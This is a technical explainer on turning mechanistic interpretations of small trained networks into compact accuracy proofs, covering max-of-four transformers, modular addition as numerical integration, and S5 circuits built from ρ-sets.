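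3. For each pair, find an upper bound on the distance between the two networks' scores. This distance is the largest error on any wrong answer's score, plus the amount by which the trained network scores the right answer lower than the idealised network does.
4. Count the pairs whose margin exceeds the distance. Their share of all pairs is the accuracy bound.

To see why this is sound, write f for the trained network's scores and g for the idealised network's. For any wrong answer,

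f(right) − f(wrong) = [g(right) − g(wrong)] − [g(right) − f(right)] − [f(wrong) − g(wrong)].

The first bracket is at least the idealised margin, and the other two together are at most the distance. If the margin exceeds the distance, the left side is positive and the trained network outputs the right answer. This argument holds even if the explanation is false, but a bad explanation produces an idealised network far from the trained one, so fewer pairs pass.

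Naive versions of steps 2 and 3 each take as much computation as brute force, because each involves every candidate answer for every pair. The explanation reduces the computation in step 2. If the idealised network is bi-equivariant, its scores depend only on how a candidate relates to the right answer. Every pair then has the same margin, so the verifier needs to run the idealised network on only one pair, after checking that π describes a bi-equivariant network.

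The trained network has no such exact symmetry, so step 3 still has to go through every pair, but it doesn't have to go through every candidate for each pair. For each candidate, the errors in the output weights form a list of m numbers, one per neuron, and their effect on the candidate's score is the dot product of this list with the hidden layer's outputs. A dot product is never larger than the product of the two lists' lengths, where the length is the square root of the sum of squares. The verifier can therefore find the longest error list once and, for each pair, multiply its length by the length of the hidden layer's output to bound the effect on every candidate's score. Errors in the input weights allow a similar shortcut.

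This reduces the computation to m|G|², but it discards information. The dot product reaches its limit only if the two lists point in the same direction. Errors unrelated to the hidden layer's output usually don't, but the verifier must still allow for the worst case.

### A group with two elements

The smallest non-trivial group shows these steps in full. It consists of +1 and −1 under ordinary multiplication. Wu and colleagues found that their S5 networks handle the sign irrep with a circuit that uses the bias and two types of neuron, a variant of the four-neuron sum given earlier. Applied to this group, the idealised network is

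score(z | x, y) = z − z · ReLU[x − y] − z · ReLU[y − x].

If x and y are equal, both ReLU terms are zero and the score is z. If they differ, one of the terms is 2 and the score is z − 2z = −z. This gives the following scores:

| x | y | Right answer | Score of +1 | Score of −1 | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
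| −1 | −1 | +1 | 1 | −1 | 2 |

The score always equals x · y · z, so it depends only on whether z is the product of x and y. Because of this property, called bi-equivariance, any one row of the table would have been enough to find the margin of 2.

Now suppose a trained network approximates this circuit, and the verifier can show that each of the network's scores is off by at most 0.5. In the worst case, the right answer's score falls from 1 to 0.5 and the wrong answer's score rises from −1 to −0.5. The distance is at most 1, which is less than 2, so all four pairs pass and the bound is 100%.

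If the scores could be off by as much as 1.2, the right answer could fall to −0.2 and the wrong one could rise to 0.2. Together, these errors would change the gap between the scores by 2.4, which is more than the right answer's lead of 2. No pair passes, so the bound is a vacuous 0%. The network may still answer everything correctly. If both scores had risen by 1.2, for example, the right answer would still lead by 2. The verifier returns 0% because it has a limit on the size of the errors but no information about their direction.

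The limit can also be larger than necessary. Suppose the trained network's only flaw is that its two neurons have output weights of −1.1z and −0.9z instead of −z. For x = +1 and y = −1, the hidden layer outputs 2 and 0, so each score is off by 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. The shortcut in step 3 multiplies the length of the error list, √(0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.14, by the length of the hidden layer's output, 2, and gives a limit of 0.28. The excess doesn't matter when the margin is 2, but it could if the margin were small.

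A sound verifier never returns more than a network's true accuracy, even when the explanation is false. For example, suppose a network ignores its inputs and always gives +1 a score of 1 and −1 a score of −1, so it is right on two of the four pairs. A researcher mistakenly submits the circuit above as its explanation, and the verifier compares the scores exactly. In the rows where x equals y, the two networks agree, so the distance is 0 and the pairs pass. In the other rows, both scores are off by 2, so the distance is 4 and the pairs fail. The verifier returns 50%, which equals the true accuracy here, though in general it can return less.

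### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues first tried the method on a task that involves no groups. The network receives four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs, and Gross told Filan that brute force takes a minute or a minute and a half. They chose four numbers because that was the longest input for which brute force was feasible. They wanted the simplest setting for testing whether formal reasoning about a network could take less computation than brute force at all.

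Gross and colleagues trained 151 one-layer transformers from different random starting weights. Each had a single attention head and no hidden layer of neurons, so it lacked the ReLU step that the explanations of 2023 left unexplained. The head divides its attention among the four input numbers and passes on a mixture of them in those proportions. They found that it gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next lower integer, and then copies whatever it attends to. For the input 40, 62, 3, 0, nearly all the attention therefore goes to 62. The copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this matters only if all four numbers are that small, which happens for roughly 0.01% of inputs.

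They used this explanation to build 102 strategies for computing a bound. One is brute force, one requires an amount of computation that grows with the cube of the vocabulary size (64 here), and the other 100 require even less computation. The bounds and operation counts below come from Gross and colleagues and are averages over the 151 networks. The numbers of sequences come from Gross's slides.

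| Strategy | Sequences to consider | Operations | Accuracy bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 16,777,216 | 2⁴⁷ (about 141 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 1,048,576 | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic | about 65,536 | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |

The cubic strategy relies on the fact that attention weights are never negative and always add up to 1. The verifier can therefore replace each input sequence with simpler ones that contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. If the network is right on all the simpler sequences formed from the original's numbers, it is right on the original. The explanation also implies that order hardly matters, so the verifier can assume the worst order instead of trying them all.

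The table shows that the cubic strategy considers a sixteenth of the sequences but needs only about one four-millionth of the operations. Considering fewer sequences therefore can't explain most of the saving. Gross and colleagues get the rest by splitting the network into separate paths, computing a table for each path once and reusing the tables for every sequence. This split applies to any transformer of the same design, so the discovery that these networks attend to large numbers and copy them doesn't account for the whole saving.

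The sub-cubic strategies depend more heavily on that discovery because they take too few steps to examine every combination of three numbers. Since small numbers get little attention, a verifier can group all third numbers that are well below the largest and assume that the most harmful one is present. If another number in the sequence is too close to the largest, the verifier counts the sequence as wrong. Such sequences do leave less room for error. With the average attention ratio of 3.4, the input 61, 61, 61, 62 gives 62 only about 53% of the attention, and the three copies of 61 share the rest.

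Gross and colleagues call this way of handling unexplained parts pessimal ablation. The verifier replaces the unexplained part with whichever of its possible values would do the most damage, and counts an input as correct only if the right answer still scores highest. An ordinary ablation replaces the part with a neutral value, such as zero or an average, which doesn't show how much harm the original part does on a particular input.

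For example, the last number in the sequence affects the scores directly as well as through the attention head. These direct contributions have an average size of about 2.5, whereas copying puts the right answer about 21.7 ahead of the average alternative. Some strategies therefore replace the actual direct contribution to each candidate answer with the largest one that any last number could make, and check whether the copied number still has the highest score. This requires one check for each possible largest number, instead of one for each combination of largest and last number.

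A verifier can get a much better bound with about the same amount of computation if it takes the worst case over the right quantities. Suppose a score is the sum of A and B. A is 10 in situation 1 and −10 in situation 2, while B is about −10 in situation 1 and about 10 in situation 2, with small variations from other causes. The sum is always close to 0. A verifier that takes the worst value of each part separately gets about −20, because it combines A from situation 2 with B from situation 1. If the researcher knows that B depends almost entirely on the situation, the verifier can first add B's average in each situation to A, then take the worst case only over the small variations. This raised the sub-cubic bound from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same amount of computation. Several other strategies that needed a similar amount gave bounds below 0.001%.

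The sub-cubic strategies treat attention as depending only on the size of the number attended to, which is more accurate for some of the 151 networks than for others. For a given strategy, Gross and colleagues got tighter bounds for the networks that fitted this description better. Even for the strategy with the clearest trend, however, the fit accounted for only 41% of the variation in the bounds.

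Gross and colleagues then extended the task to inputs too numerous to enumerate. They estimate that a brute-force proof for the largest of 20 numbers would take 2¹⁴⁸ operations, about 2⁷⁰ times the compute used to train GPT-3. The cubic strategy gave an average bound of 88.4% in under two minutes. Here the proof both tests the explanation and provides a guarantee that brute force could not. However, the experiment only made the input longer. The networks still had one layer and one attention head, and the numbers still ranged from 0 to 63.

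### What "formally checked" means here

According to Gross and colleagues, most work on formally verifying neural networks proves local robustness, meaning that small changes to a given input don't change the answer. Such proofs usually rely on the architecture alone. The accuracy bounds described here cover all inputs and use what researchers have learned about the network's particular weights.

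Each proof has two parts. The first is a general argument that a certain computation, run on any weights, returns a number no higher than the network's accuracy. The second is that computation, run on the weights of one trained network. In the two-element example, the argument is that a margin larger than the distance guarantees the right answer, and the computation finds the two numbers and compares them. The full proof includes a record of every arithmetic step, but Gross and colleagues print only the general arguments. They use the amount of computation to estimate the proof's length, since even a small network's weights take up far more space than the argument.

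The computation runs as an ordinary program, written in the machine-learning library PyTorch. In the interview with Filan, Gross said that the general argument was still "on pen and paper", although a proof assistant could handle it. A proof assistant is a program, such as Lean or Coq, that checks every step of a proof against fixed logical rules. Wu and colleagues also give their general argument as a written proof. "Formally checked" therefore does not mean checked by a proof assistant here. People have to read the argument and the code, and a mistake in either could invalidate a bound. For networks small enough to check by brute force, a bound above the true accuracy would reveal a mistake, but a bound below it could still come from a faulty argument.

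Gross is one of Coq's developers and helped to verify the encryption code behind HTTPS, the protocol for secure websites, so the gap does not reflect a lack of expertise. Proof assistants can also be applied to neural networks. A model of simple ReLU networks exists in Coq, and Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues work on verifying neural networks with proof assistants, using a language called Vehicle. But a short proof in Lean or Coq can take a long time to check, because the assistant may need long calculations to confirm a single step. For systems of this kind, Gross and colleagues therefore measure the length of the checking process instead of the length of the proof.

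Rounding leaves a further gap. The general arguments concern real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, and round after each operation. To close the gap, one would have to show that rounding changes the computed bound by at most ε and the network's own accuracy by at most ε′. A computed bound b would then guarantee an accuracy of b − ε − ε′. Gross and colleagues expect that existing methods can provide these limits, but they leave the work for later. Wu and colleagues also set rounding aside, although it visibly affects their experiments. Their idealised networks should be exactly bi-equivariant but deviate slightly when run on a computer.

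Rounding errors are tiny compared with a margin like the 2 in the example above, so they should matter only for inputs whose margin and distance are almost equal, but no one has proved this for these networks. Brute force largely avoids the problem because it runs the same rounded arithmetic as the network.

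## Modular addition: the hidden layer as numerical integration

In December 2024, Yip and colleagues explained how the hidden layer of a constant-attention network doubles an angle, the step of the pizza algorithm that Zhong and colleagues had checked only by brute force. In Yip and colleagues' account, the layer approximates an integral by adding up the areas of narrow rectangles under a curve, with each neuron supplying one rectangle. They used this account to bound the layer's error on all inputs without running the layer on them.

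Yip and colleagues trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 59. Each network has 512 hidden neurons and four attention heads, with attention fixed at one half. They trained each network on 80% of the 3,481 input pairs for 10,000 passes through the data, so that the finished network would answer every pair correctly. They studied one network in detail, with key frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22, and then trained 150 more from different random starting weights.

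### Two regularities in the weights

Because the attention is constant, each neuron receives the average of some function of a and the same function of b. In most neurons this function is close to a single cosine wave. One frequency explains over 96% of the variance in the ReLU's input and over 98% of the variance in the output weights, and the input and output frequencies almost always match. The neurons therefore fall into groups, one for each key frequency.

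The other regularity concerns phase, the amount by which a wave is shifted sideways. Ignoring strength, neuron i has the input function cos(wa + φᵢ) and gives candidate c the output weight cos(wc + ψᵢ), where w = 2πk/59 as before. Yip and colleagues found that the output phase ψᵢ is almost exactly twice the input phase φᵢ. The phases are scattered around the whole circle.

The doubling is visible in the weights of the 44 neurons listed in Yip, Agrawal and Gross's poster *ReLU MLPs Can Compute Numerical Integration*. One neuron computes ReLU(0.530x − 1.135y + 0.253), where x and y are the coordinates of the point that the layer receives, and its weight on one direction of the output is 1.326. A second neuron has input weights of −0.443 and 1.336, which point almost the opposite way, and its output weight is nearly the same, at 1.255. A third has input weights of −1.285 and −0.644, which lie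 at about a right angle to both, and its output weight is −1.423. These output weights fit the doubling because doubling an angle makes directions half a turn apart coincide and directions a quarter turn apart opposite.

### From a sum to an integral

Take the neurons of one frequency and write s = w(a + b)/2 and u = wc. By the addition formulas, the average of cos(wa + φ) and cos(wb + φ) equals cos(w(a − b)/2) · cos(s + φ). The size of the first factor is the same for every neuron in the group and can move outside the ReLU, where it becomes the factor that weakens the pizza algorithm's scores for nearly opposite inputs. What remains of the score for c is

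Σᵢ dᵢ · ReLU[cos(s + φᵢ)] · cos(u + 2φᵢ).

The number dᵢ combines the strengths of the neuron's input and output weights, scaled so that all of them add up to 2π. Now sort the neurons by phase, and draw each as a rectangle of width dᵢ whose height is the rest of the term. The rectangles go once around the circle, and their total area approximates the integral of ReLU[cos(s + φ)] · cos(u + 2φ) for φ from −π to π. This integral has an exact value:

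1. Substitute θ = s + φ. The integral still covers one full circle, and the integrand becomes ReLU[cos θ] · cos(u − 2s + 2θ).
2. The ReLU is zero unless θ lies between −π/2 and π/2, so only that half of the circle counts.
3. Split cos(u − 2s + 2θ) into cos(u − 2s) · cos 2θ − sin(u − 2s) · sin 2θ. The second part contributes nothing, because cos θ · sin 2θ takes opposite values at θ and −θ.
4. The integral of cos θ · cos 2θ from −π/2 to π/2 is 2/3.

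The result is (2/3) · cos(u − 2s), which equals (2/3) · cos(w(a + b − c)). Multiplying this by the factor that moved outside gives the pizza score.

When that factor is negative before its absolute value is taken, the ReLU receives −cos(s + φ), which equals cos(s + φ + π). Adding π to φ adds 2π to 2φ, so the integral does not change. This is why two midpoints on opposite sides of the centre lead to the same answer.

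Even a few neurons can approximate the integral closely. For example, a network for addition modulo 5 with k = 1 might have five equally strong neurons at the phases 0°, 72°, 144°, 216° and 288°. For 3 + 4, s is 252°, and only the neurons at 72° and 144° are active, each with an output of 0.81.

| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum over five neurons | −0.51 | 0.19 | 0.63 | 0.19 | −0.51 |
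| Exact integral | −0.54 | 0.21 | 0.67 | 0.21 | −0.54 |

The right answer is 2, but of the two active neurons, the one at 72° has its largest output weight on 3 and the one at 144° has its largest on 1. Their combined contributions give 2 the highest score, although every score is about 6% too small.

### Bounding the error in one pass

To turn the account into a guarantee, Yip and colleagues split the ReLU into two halves, ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2. The linear half is easy to describe completely, since it contributes one number that depends on a and c and another that depends on b and c, and a 59 × 59 table can hold them. At the main frequency it integrates to zero. The bound therefore concerns the absolute-value half, where the function under the integral is

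h(φ) = |cos(s + φ)| · cos(u + 2φ).

Its exact integral is (4/3) · cos(w(a + b − c)), which has an average absolute value of 0.85. Guessing zero for every output, with no knowledge of the layer, would therefore give an average error of 0.85. Yip and colleagues divide their errors by this baseline, so a bound is informative if it is below 1.

The steepness of h is at most √(sin²(s + φ) + 4cos²(s + φ)), which never exceeds 2 for any inputs or candidate. Each rectangle uses the value of h at one point, φᵢ, across its whole width, and h can change by at most 2t within a distance t of that point. The error for a rectangle of width d centred on its phase is therefore at most d²/2. In a trained network the weights determine the widths, so a rectangle may be off-centre or may not contain its phase at all, and its error bound is then larger. The total error bound is the sum of the rectangles' bounds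 plus a correction for output phases that are not exactly twice the input phases.

Nothing in this sum depends on a, b or c. One pass over the neurons limits the error for all 59 × 59 × 59 = 205,379 combinations of two inputs and a candidate, and the time it takes grows in proportion to the number of neurons. Brute force would have to add up the neurons' contributions separately for each combination, about 105 million terms in all. (Finding the phases in the first place means reading every weight, so the whole procedure takes time in proportion to the number of weights.)

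For the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the errors were as follows:

| Key frequency | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True relative error, by brute force | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Certified relative error | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

The layer integrates more accurately than the proof can guarantee. Part of the difference comes from the slope rule, which allows for h moving away from its sampled value at the maximum rate everywhere, always in the direction that increases the error. For N equal rectangles, each centred on its phase, these allowances add up to 2π²/N. For the five neurons in the example, this is 3.9, more than four times the 0.85 from guessing zero, although their true error is only 6%.

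Uneven phases account for more of it. At frequency 12 the average gap between neighbouring phases is 0.054, which corresponds to about 116 neurons. If these were equally strong and evenly spaced, the slope rule would give 0.17, whereas the actual weights gave 0.59 on the same scale before the correction for output phases. The standard deviation of the gaps is 0.049, almost as large as their average, which is roughly what random placement on the circle would produce. The rectangles therefore crowd together in some places and cover others thinly. In the true sum, an excess in one place partly cancels a shortage beside it, but Yip and colleagues know of no efficient way to calculate by how much. They take the loose bound as a sign that they do not fully understand how the network places its rectangles.

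### How general the account is

In 100 of the 151 networks, every neuron had the same main frequency on its input and output sides (leaving aside neurons whose largest component was constant). Another 27 had fewer than ten mismatched neurons out of 512. Yip and colleagues ran the remaining checks on the 100. In 78 of these, the doubling of phases held well at all key frequencies, with an R² (the share of variance explained) above 0.9. In 54, the average gap between phases exceeded the standard deviation of the gaps, which is a lenient test of uniformity.

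The 100 networks give 358 pairs of a network and one of its key frequencies. Brute force found errors below 0.1 for 295 of these pairs (82%). Their median certified bound was 0.40, a little under half of the 0.85 that guessing zero gives. Yip and colleagues selected the 295 pairs for their small true errors, so the median measures how well the proof works where the explanation is already known to hold. The 51 excluded networks may compute in a related way, but the bounds don't cover them.

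Independent work supports both regularities. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), He, Wang and colleagues trained a network without attention on addition modulo 23, again with 512 neurons. They found one frequency per neuron, doubled output phases and a nearly uniform spread of phases. They also replaced the ReLU with other functions after training. With the absolute value, the network still answered everything correctly, but with the linear function x its accuracy fell to 4.1%, about chance for 23 possible answers. So this network also depends on the absolute-value half of the ReLU.

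The forum post *Interpreting Modular Addition in MLPs* conjectures a natural generalisation to networks with separate weights for their two inputs, in which the output phase is the sum of the two input phases. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a ReLU network built this way with random phases is almost certain to answer correctly if it is wide enough. However, *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves a similar result with square waves in place of cosines, so success in the limit of infinite width does not distinguish the cosine account from the square-wave one.

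### Clock scores from a pizza mechanism

The integral predicts pizza scores, but the network's scores fit the clock formula better. Yip and colleagues found an R² of 0.98 for the clock formula and 0.86 for the pizza formula. When they fitted only the part of the scores that comes from the absolute-value half of the ReLU, the pizza formula reached 0.99 and the clock formula 0.85. Something outside the main integral was therefore moving the total towards the clock formula.

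They traced it to a second, weaker wave in the neurons' input functions. In about 84% of neurons across the networks, this wave has twice the main frequency. For example, neurons with a main frequency of 12 have a secondary frequency of 24, and those with a main frequency of 22 have a secondary frequency of 15, because 44 and 15 give the same cosines modulo 59. The second wave's phase is about 2φ + π, so the wave is approximately −β · cos(2wa + 2φ), where β is its strength.

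The linear half of the ReLU, which is useless at the main frequency, passes this wave through. Multiplying it by the output weight cos(wc + 2φ) and averaging over all phases gives a negative multiple of cos(w(2a − c)), and the other input gives the same multiple of cos(w(2b − c)). These two cosines add to 2 · cos(w(a − b)) · cos(w(a + b − c)). The clock's cosine appears again, now with the factor −cos(w(a − b)), which is positive when the inputs are nearly opposite, which is when the pizza scores nearly vanish.

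Suppose, for illustration, that this second contribution has a quarter of the strength of the first:

| Angle between a and b on the circle | 0° | 90° | 180° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza factor | 1 | 0.71 | 0 |
| With the secondary frequency | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.25 |

The scores still depend on a − b, but much less, because they lose some strength where they were strong and gain some where they had none. This is why a formula with no such dependence fits them so well. Zhong and colleagues tested the doubled circles on their own, which could not reveal a contribution that matters mainly where the other circles fail. Yip and colleagues nevertheless believe that the absolute-value half alone would be enough to produce right answers.

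This result shows that constant-attention networks use the pizza mechanism, even though their scores look like the clock's. Nanda and colleagues had cited the close fit between the clock formula and their network's scores as evidence for the clock mechanism. That evidence is now weaker, because a network with a pizza mechanism can fit the formula even better.

Their network had ordinary attention, which Yip and colleagues did not study. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, compared both designs across 703 trained networks and found them almost indistinguishable. In both, the points that enter the hidden layer's ReLU form the disc of midpoints on which the pizza algorithm relies. This held even for a network that Zhong and colleagues had published as an example of the clock. The scores form a ring of varying thickness because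 they depend on a − b but do not shrink to zero. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice. By contrast, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites Zhong and colleagues' report of both circuits in a single network.

The doubled frequency may be less universal than the disc. When He and colleagues trained ReLU neurons that started with a single frequency, small waves appeared in the input weights at three and five times that frequency, but not at twice it. Their main network also used all 11 available frequencies, whereas most of Yip and colleagues' networks used three to five.

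### What the proof covers

The guarantee covers only the absolute-value half of the hidden layer at each key frequency. It leaves out the secondary frequencies, the constant terms in the neurons, and the direct path around the hidden layer, which in most networks accounts for less than 3% of the variance in the scores. It also doesn't bound how far the linear half departs from zero at the main frequency. An appendix lists these terms and leaves a bound that includes them to future work.

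The certified errors alone do not give an accuracy figure. At a single frequency, the correct answer scores only slightly higher than the next-best candidate, so an error bound of half the layer's typical output is too loose to distinguish them. Certifying accuracy would require bounding the error in the difference between two candidates' scores, then combining all the key frequencies for each pair of inputs. The error in the difference is smaller than the error in either score because neighbouring candidates have similar output weights. Yip and colleagues did not carry out this analysis. An earlier workshop version, *ReLU MLPs Can Compute Numerical Integration* (2024), describes the work as preparation for proof-based verification.

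Later papers do not seem to have supplied the missing accuracy bound. He et al. prove correctness only for an idealised network with perfectly balanced phases and squaring in place of the ReLU. Moisescu-Pareja et al. study the shapes that the networks' internal values form and give no accuracy bound. The only guarantee that the trained networks modulo 59 answer all 3,481 pairs correctly still comes from running them on every pair.

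## The permutation group S5: an explanation turned into an accuracy guarantee

Yip and colleagues bounded the error of one layer of a network, but not the accuracy of the whole network. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) bounded the accuracy of whole networks that compute products in S5. In *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (an earlier title of their ICLR 2025 paper on group-operation networks), they trained 100 networks on S5, found structure in the weights that both earlier accounts had missed, and wrote a verifier that uses this structure. The verifier guarantees an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks, in about a third of the time that brute force takes, but it gives no accuracy guarantee for another 45.

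### Five vectors that S5 permutes

The standard irrep of S5 acts on a four-dimensional space, and the explanation starts from five vectors in that space, one for each object being permuted. The vector for object 1 is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) with its average, 0.2, subtracted from every coordinate, which gives b₁ = (0.8, −0.2, −0.2, −0.2, −0.2). The vectors b₂ to b₅ are built the same way for the other objects. Each vector's coordinates add up to zero, so all five lie in the four-dimensional space perpendicular to (1, 1, 1, 1, 1). Each has a dot product of 0.8 with itself and −0.2 with each of the others, so they are evenly spaced, like the corners of an equilateral triangle in two dimensions or a regular tetrahedron in three.

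A permutation that sends object 1 to 5 also moves b₁ to b₅. The 120 permutations can move a typical vector in this space to 120 different places, but these five vectors only change places with each other. They form what Wu and colleagues call a ρ-set, a finite set of vectors that the matrices of an irrep ρ permute among themselves. Other irreps also have ρ-sets, and the smallest one for the sign irrep consists of the numbers +1 and −1.

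### The circuit

Wu and colleagues found that the neurons form circuits, each with its own ρ-set and one further vector a. A circuit has a neuron for every ordered pair (b, b′) of vectors from the set, including pairs in which b and b′ are the same. With five vectors, that makes 25 neurons. (A trained network often has several neurons for one pair, but their strengths add up to about the same total for each pair.) Apart from scale, the three functions of a neuron are

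l(x) = bᵀρ(x)a,  r(y) = −aᵀρ(y)b′,  u(z) = −bᵀρ(z)b′.

Here bᵀρ(x)a is the dot product of b with the vector ρ(x)a. Adding up the neurons gives the circuit's score for a candidate z:

score(z | x, y) = −Σ [bᵀρ(z)b′] · ReLU[bᵀρ(x)a − aᵀρ(y)b′], summed over all pairs (b, b′).

For example, take a = (4, 2, 0, −2, −4). Its dot products with b₁ to b₅ are 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, which we can treat as the heights of the five objects. For the neuron with the pair (b₁, b₅), the left function is the height of the object that x sends 1 to, and the right function is minus the height of the object that y sends to 5. These values match those of the coset neuron described earlier, which tests whether x ⋆ y sends 1 to 5, so that neuron is one of the 25 in this circuit.

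Its output weight is −0.8 for candidates that send 1 to 5 and 0.2 for all others. This equals 0.2 for every candidate, minus 1 for those that send 1 to 5. Summed over all 25 neurons, the 0.2 terms add the same amount to every candidate, which is 8 with these heights. The −1 terms subtract a penalty. For a candidate z, each object i adds to the penalty the amount by which the height of x(i) exceeds the height of the object that y sends to z(i), or zero if x(i) is lower.

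If z is the right answer, these two objects are the same for every i, so there is no penalty. For any other candidate, the comparison pairs the five heights with the same five heights in a different order, so at least one object must be higher than its counterpart.

| How the candidate differs from the right answer | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0 | 8 |
| Exchanges two objects of neighbouring heights | 2 | 6 |
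| Exchanges the highest and the lowest object | 8 | 0 |
| Reverses the order of all five | 12 | −4 |

The margin is 2. Adding a sign circuit of strength 1 would double it to 4. The candidates that score 6 all differ from the right answer by a single swap, so they have the wrong parity. The sign circuit lowers their score to 5 and raises the right answer's from 8 to 9. It also raises the best candidates of the right parity from 4 to 5.

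### One margin for all 14,400 inputs

In the example, the penalty depended only on how z relates to x ⋆ y. Wu and colleagues show that this holds for every such circuit, using a change of variables. Define c = ρ(x⁻¹)b and c′ = ρ(y)b′. The matrices only permute the ρ-set, so when b and b′ run through all pairs, c and c′ do too, in a different order. Substituting them into the score changes its parts as follows:

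1. bᵀρ(x)a becomes cᵀa, because the rotation by x cancels.
2. aᵀρ(y)b′ becomes aᵀc′ by definition.
3. bᵀρ(z)b′ becomes cᵀρ(x⁻¹)ρ(z)ρ(y⁻¹)c′, which equals cᵀρ(x⁻¹ ⋆ z ⋆ y⁻¹)c′.

The score is then

score(z | x, y) = −Σ [cᵀρ(x⁻¹ ⋆ z ⋆ y⁻¹)c′] · ReLU[aᵀ(c − c′)], summed over all pairs (c, c′).

The inputs no longer appear inside the ReLU. They appear only in x⁻¹ ⋆ z ⋆ y⁻¹, which is the identity e exactly when z = x ⋆ y. This property, called bi-equivariance, means that changing the inputs rearranges the 120 scores among the candidates without changing the scores themselves.

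The derivation requires that a circuit's matrices permute the set, that every pair be present with the same total strength, and that *a* be the same for all pairs. If these conditions hold, a verifier can run the idealised network once, with *x* = *y* = *e*, and subtract the highest wrong score from the score of *e* to get the margin on all 14,400 inputs.

Bi-equivariance guarantees only that the right answer wins for every input or for none. Wu and colleagues give a heuristic reason why it should win. When z is right, the ReLU is zero for the pairs with c = c′, whose output weights would count most heavily against z. They also prove that, whatever a is, no candidate can score higher than the right answer for irreps obtained by removing only the constant direction from a permutation of coordinates, as with the five vectors above. This proof does not exclude ties, because if a gave two objects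 the same height, exchanging them would not change the score. They have no general proof for the remaining irreps, but the accuracy bound doesn't depend on one, because the verifier calculates the margin and would return a bound of 0% if the margin were not positive.

Wu and colleagues found the circuit by simplifying the weights in stages. They first wrote each neuron's three functions as weighted sums of the entries of its irrep's matrices. For the standard irrep, this gives three 4 × 4 tables of coefficients. They guessed, by analogy with the doubled phases in modular addition, that the output table would be a multiple of the product of the other two, and it approximately was. Each table was also close to rank one, so two vectors approximately determine all 16 of its entries. One of these vectors, a, was the same for the left and right functions. When they clustered the remaining vectors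 from all the neurons, the cluster centres formed a ρ-set.

Later theory accounts for part of this structure. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for any finite group, training drives each neuron towards a single irrep, with rank-one tables that have the same product relation. The proof covers networks whose neurons square their input instead of applying a ReLU, trained on the whole multiplication table. For groups like S5, where the order of multiplication matters, the theorem describes each neuron separately. It does not establish that the neurons together cover every pair in a ρ-set, which the change of variables requires.

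### How irreps and cosets fit together

Both earlier explanations of S5 networks follow from the form bᵀρ(x)a. This expression is a weighted sum of the entries of ρ(x), as Chughtai and colleagues had observed, and it is constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues had observed. For example, when b = b₁, all 24 permutations that send object 1 to the same place give the same value.

Wu and colleagues also prove the converse, that a function must have this form, with b in a ρ-set, if it uses a single irrep and is constant on the cosets of some non-trivial subgroup. Both properties are needed. The trace of the standard irrep is a sum of that irrep's matrix entries, so it uses a single irrep, but it equals 4 only at the identity and therefore cannot be constant on the cosets of a non-trivial subgroup. Adding 1 to each of the five heights gives a function with values 5, 3, 1, −1 and −3, which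 is still constant on cosets but also contains the trivial irrep. The coset account permits such functions and does not explain why the trained neurons do not compute them.

For any single weight function, Wu and colleagues only combine what the two earlier teams had observed. Their new findings are how a neuron's three functions relate to each other and how the neurons divide up the pairs. An accuracy proof depends on both findings, which the earlier accounts lacked.

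Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, accept that this unifies the two accounts, and add that the rank-one structure is essentially equivalent to the claim about ρ-sets. This is only loosely true. Any vector belongs to some ρ-set, since a finite group can move it to only finitely many places, but a typical vector in the standard irrep belongs to a set of 120, and a full circuit for that set would need 14,400 neurons. The circuits in trained networks are feasible because their sets are small. The dispute is not entirely over, since *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* still describes the coset results as refuting the irrep account, and proposes a different unification based on "approximate cosets" of neighbouring numbers.

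### Which irreps the networks use

The ρ-sets may also explain why Chughtai and colleagues' networks used the standard irrep more often than the other four-dimensional irrep, which is the standard irrep multiplied by the sign. In that other irrep, odd permutations also reverse the vectors, so the set must contain both the five vectors and their five opposites. A full circuit then needs 10² = 100 neurons, compared with 25 for the standard irrep.

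| Irrep of S5 | Smallest ρ-set | Neurons in a full circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (dimension 4) | 5 | 25 |
| First of dimension 5 | 6 | 36 |
| Standard times sign (dimension 4) | 10 | 100 |
| Second of dimension 5 | 10 | 100 |
| Dimension 6 | 20 | 400 |

Wu and colleagues report that ranking the irreps by these set sizes matches how often Chughtai and colleagues' networks learned them, whereas ranking them by dimension does not. For instance, the first five-dimensional irrep has larger matrices than the standard irrep times the sign, yet it appeared more often. The six-dimensional irrep never appeared, and a full circuit for it would not fit into 128 neurons.

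The match is slightly less exact than Wu and colleagues state. Their table of smallest sets lists 12 vectors for the second irrep of dimension five, but it also lists 12 permutations that leave each vector in place. This implies a set of 120 / 12 = 10 vectors, which agrees with their own list of the ways S5 can permute a set. The set sizes therefore do not predict which of the two irreps with 100-neuron circuits should be more common. They also noticed the pattern in existing results, so it is a plausible explanation but not a tested prediction. Marchetti and colleagues derive a different preference, for irreps of low dimension, and confirm it on the symmetries of a triangle, but dimension alone cannot distinguish the two four-dimensional irreps of S5.

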